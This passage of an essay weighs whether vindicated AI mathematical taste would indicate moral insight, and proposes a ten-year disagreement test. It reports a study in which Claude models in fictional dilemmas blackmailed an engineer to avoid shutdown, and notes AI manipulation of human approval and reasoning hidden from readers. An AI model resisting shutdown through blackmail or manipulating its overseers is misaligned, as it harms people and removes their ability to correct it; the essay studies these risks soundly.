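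Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. An AI may be able to predict that people will approve of a plan described one way and reject the same plan described another way. It can't just ask them which description is fair, because how it asks could also determine their answer. It needs its own understanding of where persuasion becomes manipulation, in situations that no human persuader has faced. Carlsmith thinks mistakes about this could be catastrophic, though he also points out that people get many philosophical questions wrong without catastrophe.

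He compares ethics with other subjects that are hard to check, such as forecasting. Researchers can't yet grade a forecast about 2040, but they can grade older or shorter-term ones and learn which methods work. In ethics, he writes, "you never get any empirical feedback of this kind". People can find out where a consensus forms, but that doesn't show whether the consensus is right. By this standard, judgments of mathematical significance are like forecasts because they can be tested, which supports the critic who says that the testable part of taste is the part least like morality.

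### Wei Dai's doubts

Dai is more pessimistic than Carlsmith or Bentham's Bulldog. In *Please, Don’t Roll Your Own Metaethics*, Dai recalls a cryptography internship where someone had invented a random number generator and was confident that it was secure. Dai had no experience in that area but soon found a way to predict the numbers, and the inventor gave up. Philosophers rarely have such a "clean attack", because when they show that a theory has an unwelcome consequence, its defender can always accept the consequence.

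Dai concludes that nobody should build a powerful AI on the confident assumption that one theory of what morality is is correct. If there are objective moral truths, aligning AI with human values is the wrong goal, and developers should build a system that can find and follow those truths. If there are none, a system built to follow them could be disastrous. Dai prefers designs that would have acceptable results under every plausible theory, and supports a pause in AI development.

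In the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019), Dai says that a safe system may need to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, and that this requires progress on understanding what good philosophical reasoning is. If people haven't made that progress by the time AI reaches human level, Dai doubts that AI will be much help. Rohin Shah replies that AI might narrow the gap between technical and philosophical progress. He suggests that people are only just capable of philosophy, so there may be more room for improvement there. He calls this intuition fragile and probably wrong, and it is hard to think of evidence that would settle it in advance.

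If an AI's taste in mathematics repeatedly turned out to be right, that would be some evidence for Shah's side, because it would show AI doing better than people at a kind of judgment that nobody knows how to define. It would do less to answer Dai's worry about persuasion, because a system with excellent judgment could also be excellent at talking people into things.

### Does moral training carry over?

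The argument from taste to morality assumes that what a system learns in one area can affect how it behaves in another. The best evidence on this comes from training within ethics, where what the system learns is much more closely related to the behavior being tested than mathematical taste is to morality.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds evidence of his affair, which it could use for blackmail. Averaged over three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

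They then tried examples in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI only gives advice. These worked about as well as their largest set of examples modelled on the test, with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered greatly. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

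Moral training can carry over from giving advice to taking action, and it seems to carry over better when it includes reasons. This is mildly encouraging for the argument from taste. It also suggests that researchers who want broad judgment should teach a system why one theorem is better than another, since rewarding it for picking the better one may not be enough.

But Kutasov and colleagues taught models values that Anthropic had already written down, and the models became more likely to act on them. This did not involve any correct moral judgment that went beyond what people already believed. Training on cases similar to those in the test raised test scores but did not improve results on held-out audits, so a model can score well without having learned something that applies more broadly.

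The outlook was less encouraging by December, when Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it harder to judge a system's moral conclusions by reading the reasons it gives.

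If moral training often fails to carry over to other moral situations, we should expect even less carry-over from mathematics to morality. If only 10% of systems with vindicated mathematical taste had moral insight, rather than the 30% assumed earlier, a vindicated departure would raise the chance of moral insight from 6% to just 8%.

### A ten-year test

Researchers could start collecting the most useful evidence now by recording where an AI disagrees with experts about significance, then scoring who was right after ten years. Having AI systems develop the rival ideas would be quicker, but waiting would show which ideas mathematicians and other users independently find a need for.

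In 2027, for example, researchers could take 1,000 new theorems and definitions from many fields. A panel of experts and an AI system would separately predict which ones people outside the original field will use by 2037, and how. The researchers would save a list of the cases where the two strongly disagree, along with a copy of the system. They would publish only a digital fingerprint of the list, which would reveal any later change to it. If they published the list itself, mathematicians might work on the AI's choices because the AI had chosen them.

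They would also have to decide in advance what counts as using an idea. By 2037 AI systems will probably do much of the work in mathematics. If they share the frozen system's taste, that alone may lead them to use the ideas it rated highly. A stricter rule would count an idea only if it helps solve a problem that people in another field had listed in 2027.

Suppose 150 disagreements have a clear winner by 2037. If the disagreements are independent, an AI no better than the panel would win 90 or more only about 1% of the time. The researchers should spread the cases across fields, because if 100 of them concerned the same fashionable subject, one lucky guess about it could decide the result. They should also test a simple program that predicts the winners from the authors' past citations. If that program beat the experts too, the AI's success would be much less impressive.

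Ten years may be too short to judge an idea, since Ramanujan's mock theta functions needed 82. A test that sets aside undecided cases favours ideas whose value becomes clear quickly, so a system that is good at recognising ideas that take longer could lose.

The same systems could answer a set of moral questions in 2027. Nobody could score those answers in 2037, because later agreement is weak evidence that a moral judgment was right. But if researchers had tested twenty systems with different training, they could check whether the ones with the best mathematical taste agreed with one another about ethics more than the rest did. If they did, and their training texts didn't explain the agreement, that would be some direct evidence that mathematical taste and moral insight go together.

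### What a success would mean

If AI taste in mathematics were vindicated, robust moral realists would have one less reason to doubt that AI could have moral insight, because they could no longer assume that AI is unable to improve on human judgment without feedback on the case in hand. But a robust moral fact need never become apparent at all, whereas the significance of a mathematical idea eventually becomes apparent through the proofs it makes possible. A realist who wanted to infer moral insight from vindicated taste would still need something like Huemer's view that minds can recognise moral truths, and a reason to think that AI systems have the same ability.

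Realists also have a special reason to want AI that can depart from human opinion. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could just as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. Forethought's *Project ideas* warns that people may lock in poorly considered views, and may never correct them in subjects like ethics that have few objective standards. A realist could reasonably treat an AI whose mathematical taste has been vindicated as a perceptive stranger, and consider its moral objections without deferring to them.

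The same result would be stronger evidence of moral insight to someone who thinks moral truth depends on how suitable judges would respond. The test measures whether a system can anticipate what people will value once they know more, and on this view moral insight is largely the same skill. The main difference is that after ten years people have new theorems to judge mathematics by, but their moral views may have changed only because their political loyalties did.

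Expressivists could call an AI's moral departure an insight only if they came to share the attitude behind it, so the mathematical result would at most persuade them to listen. Error theorists assign zero probability to any system having moral insight. No evidence can raise a probability of zero, so the result would not change their view of ethics.

One commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post predicts that an AI far smarter than any human will tell us that moral realism is false, and that philosophers will refuse to accept it. If an AI whose taste had long proved reliable said this, realists who were ready to learn from it about justice would have to take its view of realism seriously too.
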